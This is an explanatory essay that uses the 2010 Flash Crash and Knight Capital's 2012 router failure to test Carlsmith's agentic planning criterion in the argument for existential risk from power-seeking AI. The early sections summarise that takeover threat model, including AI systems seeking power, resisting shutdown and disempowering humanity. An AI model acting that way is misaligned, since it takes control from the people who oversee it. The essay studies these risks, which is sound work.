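# Flash Crashes, Trading Algorithms and the Agentic Planning Criterion for Dangerous AI

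## What is the agentic planning criterion, and what would count against it?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one happened on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points that afternoon and regained most of the loss by 3:07 p.m. For a few minutes, the market was worth $1 trillion less, according to WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later* (2011). Automated trading programs took part in the fall, apparently following simple rules about when and how much to trade. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital caused the firm heavy losses in under an hour, again apparently without planning.

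Flash crashes raise a difficulty for a prominent argument about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) confined the argument to systems that make and carry out plans. The agentic planning criterion is this use of planning to decide which AI systems an argument about existential risk covers. If programs that don't plan can do enormous harm, the criterion may direct attention to the wrong property, or it may never have been meant to cover this sort of harm. The trading programs were crude by current standards, but people do discuss them as AI failures. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, includes material on the 2010 crash.

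### Carlsmith's argument

The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, (1) it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness; (2) people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars in total; (5) this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

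Premise 4 covers only damage that AI systems do by seeking power because of problems with their objectives. Readers may compare its trillion-dollar figure with the 2010 flash crash, but a trillion dollars lost for some other reason would not make the premise true.

Philosophers still argue over the premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation but disputes the support for premises 3 and 4. Thorstad argues that power may well be useful for many goals, but that it does not follow that a system would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. That dispute is about what planning systems would do, while the trading cases raise the prior question of whether an account of dangerous AI should start from planning systems.

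Carlsmith defines the three properties as follows. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Examples include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

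Carlsmith defines strategic awareness by the models that a system uses in making plans, so a program that does not plan cannot have it. Such a program fails two of the three tests, however capable it is. Whether a program passes therefore depends heavily on how broadly one reads the planning condition.

### What counts as planning

Carlsmith starts with a familiar kind of human thinking, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. The planner has a world model, a representation of how actions lead to outcomes. The planner uses this model to predict the consequences of possible actions, which is called lookahead, and then selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

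People dispute whether even humans literally choose their actions using a model and objectives. Carlsmith avoids this dispute by asking only for something "close enough". For his argument, a system counts as planning if we can justifiably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has a model and objectives and chooses accordingly. It doesn't have to use any particular algorithm.

The definition is loose in other ways too. A planner need not contain an explicit formula for its objective. Its goals may be short-term or change with circumstances. It may plan only when someone gives it a task, or plan only a single action. Observers may find it hard to tell whether it is planning. It may also consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans, so showing that no individual trading program planned does not quite show that no larger system did.

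*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) equates agentic planning with goal-directedness, which it describes as consistently pursuing goals over long periods. This is narrower than Carlsmith's notion. Almost any program that works from minute to minute would fail it, so it is a poor test for the trading cases. A program that fails Carlsmith's broader test is a much better candidate for a counterexample to the criterion.

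Some of Carlsmith's examples are clear. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to plan its moves, is an agentic planner. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are too, as are various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understood them. AlphaGo still lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill, robots that twitch at random and forest fires are not planners. A forest fire still meets several proposed definitions of agency, because it brings about the same kind of result fairly reliably from many starting points. It can also do terrible damage, so Carlsmith's own list already includes a very destructive non-planner.

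Carlsmith leaves other cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out long and flexible strategies, but it is unclear to what extent the system represents their long-term consequences. It was also unclear whether a text predictor like GPT-3 did anything like planning when it produced text.

Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that pulling a hand away from a hot stove seems more like a basic "if-then" in the nervous system than a plan. Yet all complex cognition consists of many simpler steps, so the presence of if-then rules does not settle whether a behaviour resembles planning a trip. AlphaGo is also, at bottom, a long series of simple instructions. To show that a trading program did not plan, one has to look at what its rules do together.

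In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith added a distinction between being able to plan and acting on a plan. A language model may write a decent business plan when asked, without choosing its words by predicting the text's effects and comparing them with those of alternatives. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already act on plans, at least in a weak sense. Under this distinction, a trading program with a forecasting component is a planner in the relevant sense only if the forecasts drive its orders.

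### Reactive policies

The natural contrast to a planner is a reactive policy, a rule that maps current or recent inputs straight to an action, without comparing the predicted results of alternatives. In symbols, a reactive policy has the form

action = f(recent observations)

while a planner follows something closer to

action = the option *a* for which U(M(s, a)) is highest.

Here *s* is the present situation and *a* is an option. M is the world model, which predicts the outcome of taking *a* in *s*, and U scores how well that outcome serves the objective. The planner predicts the outcome of each of several options and takes the option whose outcome scores best. A reactive policy has no world model and does not compare options.

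A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is below 19 degrees will run it all night if somebody leaves a window open in January. A planning controller would predict the temperature and the fuel bill with the heating on and with it off, and might well turn it off because the extra warmth was not worth the money.

A planner with a fixed model and a fixed objective also produces a definite action in each situation, so in principle its choices could be listed in one enormous table that has the form of f. A planner and a reactive policy can therefore behave identically over a given period. Their behavior can differ when the consequences of an action change. The planner may then choose differently if its model reflects the change, while the reactive policy continues as before unless the change appears in the few observations it uses.

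### The vocabulary of trading

Each product on an exchange has an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell it at stated prices. A limit order adds an offer to the list, such as an offer to buy 100 shares for no more than $10.00 each. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best prices on the list.

Suppose the order book for a share holds offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.95. A market order to sell 600 shares uses up the offers at $10.00 and $9.99 and takes 300 of the 500 at $9.95, so the price falls 0.5% to $9.95. If most of those buyers withdraw, leaving offers for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 400 at $9.00, the same order drives the price down 10% to $9.00. The second book has far less liquidity, which is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

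Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, traders who post offers to both buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. They buy from a seller who arrives now and sell to a buyer who arrives later. In the meantime they bear the risk that the price will fall, and they can bear only a limited amount of it.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. The 2010 crash centred on the E-mini S&P 500 future, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, since gains on the futures will offset losses on the shares if the market falls.

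Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed E-mini trading on that day from transaction records. In a summary for the LSE Business Review they quote the joint report of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, on a program that sold E-minis for a mutual fund company. This was an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a rule. It had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth about $4.1 billion, and it aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long or short a time the sale took. The rule fits on one line:

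contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute.

The target would be 1,800 contracts if 20,000 had traded in the previous minute, and 5,400 if 60,000 had. As the regulators describe it, the rule has the form f(recent observations) and takes a single number as its input.

A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Some of these firms do much of what market makers do, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that they also tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, which traditional market makers do not. The researchers classified accounts by how they traded, so we can't tell from the labels what went on inside the programs. A program that sells just before a fall may be forecasting the fall and choosing to sell because of it, or it may be reacting to some signal that usually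 comes before a fall.

### Three conditions for a counterexample

A trading failure counts against the agentic planning criterion only if the system did not plan, it contributed to the harm, and the harm is of the kind the criterion is meant to track.

Whether a system planned should depend on Carlsmith's generous definition, so a simple-looking rule is not enough evidence to settle the question. The program itself must also do the planning. People at the mutual fund company decided to sell, and somebody chose the 9% rule, presumably with some idea of what it would do. Carlsmith counts companies and other agents that consist largely of people as human, so their foresight does not make the program an AI planner.

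Contribution needs separate proof because thousands of traders and programs are active in a market at once, and being present during a crash is not the same as causing it. One way to test for it is to compare what happened with what would have happened that afternoon without the program, or with a person doing its job. Whether the selling program contributed to the 2010 crash is disputed. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner, found no single culprit. In his account, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets and liquidity was already drying up when the 75,000-contract sale sent them into shock. The market-data firm Nanex went further, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), and concluded that the selling program had no market impact, because it posted limit orders and waited for buyers, which adds liquidity to the book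 instead of using it up. If Nanex was right, the program, which is the plainest example of a reactive policy in the crash, was not a cause of it.

The kind of harm is the hardest of the three conditions to set, because it is easy to make it too broad or too narrow. If any large loss counts, forest fires already refute the criterion, since they cause large losses without planning. If the harm has to come from power-seeking, nothing could count against the criterion, because power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense already involves planning. A fair condition has to describe the harm by its result and leave the cause open. In Carlsmith's argument, that result is humanity permanently losing control of its future, so a counterexample would have to be a case where systems that do not plan cause that loss, or start a process that plausibly could.

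## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

Most accounts of the crash start from the joint report that staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published at the end of September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary. The report describes two collapses, one in the E-mini future and a second in the shares of individual companies and funds. Later researchers have mostly accepted its timeline but disagree about the causes.

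### A nervous market

American markets opened that morning to bad news about the European debt crisis, and the price of insurance against a default by the Greek government rose. At about 1 p.m. New York time, the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around then, brief automatic pauses in trading individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange became much more frequent than usual. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow had lost about 2.5%, and the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, had risen 22.5% since the opening.

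Liquidity had fallen too. The standing offers to buy E-minis dropped from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. Offers to buy SPY fell less, from about $275 million to $220 million. SPY is an exchange-traded fund, meaning its shares trade on a stock exchange. It follows the S&P 500, as the E-mini does, so the two prices normally move together.

Days of market stress do not usually end in a crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compares 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, a day of similar stress and record message traffic at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. Trading rates and price swings looked similar on the two days until the crash began, but trading on 9 August stayed orderly.

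### The sale and the first collapse

At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to hedge shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. A customer with such a large order can give it to an intermediary, enter smaller orders by hand or use an execution algorithm. The company used the algorithm with the 9% rule, which ignored price and time.

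The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the algorithm sold the same number in about 20 minutes. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

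At first there were enough buyers. Some were fundamental buyers, investors who wanted to hold the contracts for a while. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and simultaneously sold SPY or the underlying shares to profit from any gap between the prices, which passed some of the selling pressure on to the stock market. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries also bought. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, and as a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce the holding. In the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's total volume.

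The selling algorithm responded to the rise in volume by sending its orders faster. Selling a fixed share of volume is a sensible way to avoid swamping a market if high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, volume was a poor guide to demand because intermediaries were buying contracts and reselling them almost at once. Each resale added to the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

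The E-mini fell about 3% from 2:41 to the end of 2:44, and SPY fell by about as much. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The firms were rapidly passing contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, to the day's low of 1,056. By then the remaining offers to buy E-minis totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

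At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is meant for cases where stop orders (instructions to trade once the price reaches a given level) could set one another off. Kirilenko and colleagues say the E-mini's limit was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

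The selling algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold more contracts after the pause, mostly while prices were rising, than it had on the way down. It used the same formula throughout, and this pattern fits a formula that didn't depend on price.

### The second collapse

The prices of many individual shares and funds collapsed at about 2:45, as the E-mini reached its low. Many of the firms that normally post offers in the stock market use systems that stop trading automatically when prices move too far, so that people can assess the situation before trading resumes. The fall in the index set off many of these systems at once.

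The people in charge then had to decide whether to continue trading. According to the joint report, they worried that the prices might come from faulty data, that their systems might not cope with the volume, and that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A number of firms went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could follow only some of their usual securities. Others offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. The second collapse was therefore due in large part to human judgement and not only to algorithms.

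Orders to sell kept arriving. Some wholesale firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, and falling prices triggered many small investors' stop orders to sell. For some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, which market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. These are offers to buy at absurdly low prices or to sell at absurdly high ones. Market makers don't expect anyone to trade at these prices, but market orders are filled at them when nothing better is left. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 a share at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. One purchase of Apple shares went through at almost $100,000 a share.

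These extreme prices affected a small part of the market. About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges agreed after the close to cancel those trades. By about 3:00 most securities had returned to normal prices, and the Dow ended the day 348 points down.

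### How much did the sale matter?

There is broad agreement that the market was already stressed and thin before 2:32, that a very large sale then began, and that intermediaries could absorb only a small part of it. No economic news explains why prices fell so fast and then recovered. The main disagreements are about how much the sale mattered, whether high-frequency traders made the fall worse, why arbitrage failed to support the E-mini, what part the London trader Navinder Sarao played, and what stopped the fall.

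The regulators' account centred on the sale. They concluded that automated execution of a large order can trigger extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), Waddell & Reed had already said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini on the day of the crash and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

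The number seems about right, since FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* also says that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. But the number is a weak defence, because this seller was far larger than most of the others. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, over 40% of the fundamental sellers' total. Without those, and with nothing else changed, there would have been enough buyers for the remaining 45,000 or so. This estimate is crude, since some people presumably bought because the price had fallen and others sold because it was falling, but it suggests that the sale made a large difference.

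In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found that a crash of this kind can be extremely costly for a large seller, who has to accept the low prices. This makes the company's statement that it meant no harm easier to believe.

Menkveld and Yueshen also had order data from Waddell & Reed. They found that half of the sell orders were market orders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Nanex's argument that the algorithm had no market impact because it only posted limit orders therefore fails for about half of its orders.

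Aldrich and colleagues tested the regulators' explanation with a simulation of two high-frequency traders and one ordinary agent that represents everyone else. The ordinary agent buys, sells and posts offers at random. The high-frequency traders wait until the price has moved at least two steps in one direction, then trade in that direction. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by more than 5% within about a minute. The researchers ran each version 100 times, first with balanced trading and then with the ordinary agent's orders tilted towards selling by roughly 9%, to imitate the Waddell & Reed sale.

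| Ordinary agent's share of turns | Crashes with balanced trading | Crashes with the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In this model the sale makes a crash more likely, but the shortage of ordinary traders matters much more, and crashes can happen without any large sale. The result depends on the rule given to the high-frequency traders, which Aldrich and colleagues say is not meant to describe real firms accurately. The simulation supports the regulators' account only by showing that a crash could happen that way.

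### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues had much better evidence about who traded. Their records covered every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with account identifiers for the buyer and the seller, across more than 15,000 accounts. They used only the three days before the crash to find accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. An account's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute position had to stay close to its end-of-day position. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts kept their labels on 6 May, so their behaviour in the crash did not affect how they were classified.

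On each of the four days, high-frequency traders kept their net position within about 4,000 contracts and market makers within 1,500. Together they never held more than 6,000 net. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000, so these firms could not have absorbed the order without taking on far more risk than usual.

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. In normal trading, market makers tended to buy when the price was falling and sell when it was rising, which steadies a market. High-frequency traders tended to do the opposite over very short periods. The researchers found that during the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed.

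Despite this finding, the high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse, because trading that does little harm in a deep market can do much more in a thin one. Their sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with a significant further drop in price, whereas the market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. The high-frequency traders were also quick to take the last offers at a price before it changed. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34% of all selling that took up standing offers to buy, but for 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step and only 15% in the first 100 contracts afterwards. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

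The study's records cover only completed trades, so they cannot be used to check whether high-frequency traders cancelled offers to buy as the price fell. The fall was also short, which makes a change in the traders' behaviour harder to detect. The study does not independently confirm the regulators' account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of their narrative on an early version of the paper.

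### Why didn't arbitrage support the E-mini?

A large seller of E-minis normally benefits from buyers in the stock market as well. If the E-mini becomes cheap compared with SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the gap closes. Menkveld and Yueshen argue, on evidence they describe as suggestive, that this link broke and left the seller dependent on the few buyers in the E-mini order book.

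By their estimate, which Aldrich and colleagues report, the link broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and recovered at about 2:53:33. The E-mini had already been falling for more than three minutes when the link broke, so the breakdown cannot explain how the crash began. It may explain why the E-mini fell so steeply in the last minute before the pause.

Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares up to the pause. Both accounts could be true if the firms were trading too little to close the gap. Slow communication does not seem to have been the problem before the pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that offers for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange were still responding to E-mini price changes within about 7 or 8 milliseconds, as on a normal day. That response disappeared when E-mini trading resumed and did not return until about 2:55.

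The gap was largest after the pause. For roughly three minutes from 2:46:30, SPY cost more than the E-mini, at times by the equivalent of five or more index points. Anybody able to buy the E-mini and sell SPY should have made an easy profit, but Aldrich and colleagues suggest that too few firms were able to. A clearing firm guarantees an arbitrageur's trades and limits how large a position the arbitrageur can hold in each market. In ordinary trading, prices go up and down and the positions largely cancel out. On 6 May the price moved one way for several minutes, so the arbitrageurs may have reached their limits and had to wait for new firms to arrive. This is a conjecture, but it fits Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that intermediaries also had little room for more risk.

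### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. If Sarao's orders caused the crash, a person's deliberate deception is part of the explanation, and the crash is weaker evidence of what simple programs can do by themselves.

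According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program usually offered 600 contracts at each of the fourth- to seventh-best sell prices in the order book, or 2,400 in all. Buyers were unlikely to reach those prices before he moved or cancelled the orders. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his orders put $170 million to over $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini and for a time made up 20–29% of all offers to sell. They were almost as large as all the offers to buy combined.

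Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one count of spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served (four months in a British prison) and a year of home confinement. The convictions do not establish whether he caused the crash, because neither offence requires causing a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They used data from 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011 to measure how an excess of sell orders at each level of the order book related to the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. A second analysis, which followed the effects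 for about two minutes, also found tiny effects. In the simpler analysis, the effect at Sarao's levels was statistically significant only if the sample included the day of the crash, as one would expect if he was spoofing heavily on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

The order book shows an unusual excess of sell orders before the crash, at the levels where Sarao was active. But similar excesses had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. An expert working for the government, however, had found that such imbalances significantly affect prices.

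The estimates are averages over mostly ordinary days, and an order that has no effect in a deep market might matter in one close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some trading programs may have looked that far down the order book and reacted, and that nobody can now rule this out. But they argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the result. He had used the same methods on many other days without anything like it happening. The regulators' 2010 report explained the crash without mentioning him.

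### What stopped the fall?

The regulators credited the five-second pause with giving traders time to reconsider and buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because prices seem to have kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and they turned upward only when something else changed.

From about 2:42:45, delayed SPY prices had been mixing with current ones in the public record of trades. The delayed prices came from off-exchange trades, which firms could report up to 90 seconds later without marking them as late. As a result, the recorded price of SPY jumped rapidly between old and new values. Gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times that day, all after the delays began. Six other sampled days had such a gap, and each had only one.

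A program receiving SPY prices that jumped back and forth might reasonably have stopped trading until the data made sense again. The delayed prices paused about 15 seconds after the E-mini resumed trading, and the market turned around then. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the five-second pause may have helped only indirectly, by giving the firms with late reports time to catch up. They call this evidence preliminary, and the delays may simply have resulted from the frantic trading. The regulators had also looked at delays in market data and did not think they were the main cause of the crash.

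## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012?

Knight Capital was a brokerage in Jersey City, New Jersey, that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost over $460 million. The most detailed public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

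### The router and the disused code

Knight's router, SMARS, was a program that received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. To fill each incoming order, known as a parent order, the router sent out one or more smaller child orders, depending on how much liquidity was available. A parent order to buy 500 shares might become five child orders for 100 shares each.

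The router's code included a part called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers, where other code could still activate it. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

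The SEC did not publish the code, but a simplified version of Power Peg before the move would look like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < size of parent order:
    send a child order
    filled = filled + shares traded
```

With a parent order of 500 shares and child orders of 100, *filled* reaches 500 after five trades and the loop ends. Moving the counter had the effect of deleting the last line:

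```
filled = 0
while filled < size of parent order:
    send a child order
```

Now *filled* stays at 0, which is always less than 500, so the loop never ends. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Unlike Power Peg, the mutual fund company's selling algorithm in 2010 stopped after 75,000 contracts.

### The missed server

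The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code to let its customers take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg.

Knight also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" made the router use the new program on a server with the new code, but it still activated Power Peg on a server with the old code.

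Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that an installation script failed without giving any warning, but the SEC's findings don't mention a script.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005, chosen a new flag or updated all eight servers, the router would not have run the broken loop that morning. *Everything but the Software* (2026) discusses the case as a precedent for problems with AI coding agents and stresses the seven-year gap between the 2005 change and the failure. An engineer who examined only the new program would not have found the fault.

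### Forty-five minutes of trading

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran the broken Power Peg code. Over about 45 minutes, it processed 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second, and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so few would have looked odd in isolation.

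Knight's staff tried to find the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a common response when trouble follows an update. But only the new code had kept Power Peg from running on those servers, so the orders still arriving with the flag set to "yes" now activated it there as well.

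Officials on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange had noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. But Knight had no procedure for when its technical staff should disconnect a faulty system.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, which meant it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. The loss was about 7% of the two amounts combined. A loss on both sides is unsurprising, since the router's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, and Knight then had to reverse the trades without the router's orders keeping prices at those levels.

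### Effects on other traders

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14, according to the news report *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

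Other traders gained or lost depending on whether they were buying or selling. For example, someone selling a stock that the router was buying got a better price than usual, while other buyers paid too much. The SEC did not estimate these gains and losses, so the $460 million covers only Knight's own loss.

The exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Knight therefore had to bear the cost of nearly all its router's trades.

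### Warnings and missing controls

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails about other orders, which were meant for trading before the opening. The e-mails mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

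The firm did have several safeguards, but none of them could stop the router.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A cap that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades | Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure |
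| A program that displayed the firm's positions | It relied on people to watch it, did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when volume was high |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The account in the second row held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Senior staff saw its positions growing as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly trace the source because the account collected trades from several places. By the end, positions thousands of times larger than the account's limit had built up in it or passed through it.

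The most obvious missing control was a comparison between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it. Even without any information about Power Peg, a program that only compared the two totals could have detected that the router was trading far more shares than customers had ordered.

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, warns against treating the SEC's findings as a full explanation of the accident. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he points out that the regulator's job was to identify broken rules, so the findings list what people failed to do but include little about why their choices seemed reasonable at the time. Engineers receive many automatic messages that turn out not to matter, so the 97 e-mails are easier to pick out now than they were then. Allspaw also asks whether anyone would judge Knight's precautions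 so harshly if the same mistakes had cost $1,000.

These are fair objections to blaming the technician, and they show how little the public knows about decisions inside the firm. They cast little doubt on the account of how the loop ran. The danger was also visible beforehand. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

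### The market access rule and the penalty

The SEC brought the case under its market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, including brokers that let customers use that access. They must have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken or duplicate orders, as well as orders that would put a customer or the firm over preset financial limits. They must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

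Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule required. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

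In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC also censured the firm and found that it had broken rules on short selling, because the router had sold many shares that Knight had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

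### What became of the firm

Knight first put its loss at $440 million, The New York Times reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). It later raised the figure to $461.1 million before tax, including related costs, in its results for the third quarter of 2012. The firm's market value fell by roughly 75% in two days, according to *Software is infrastructure*.

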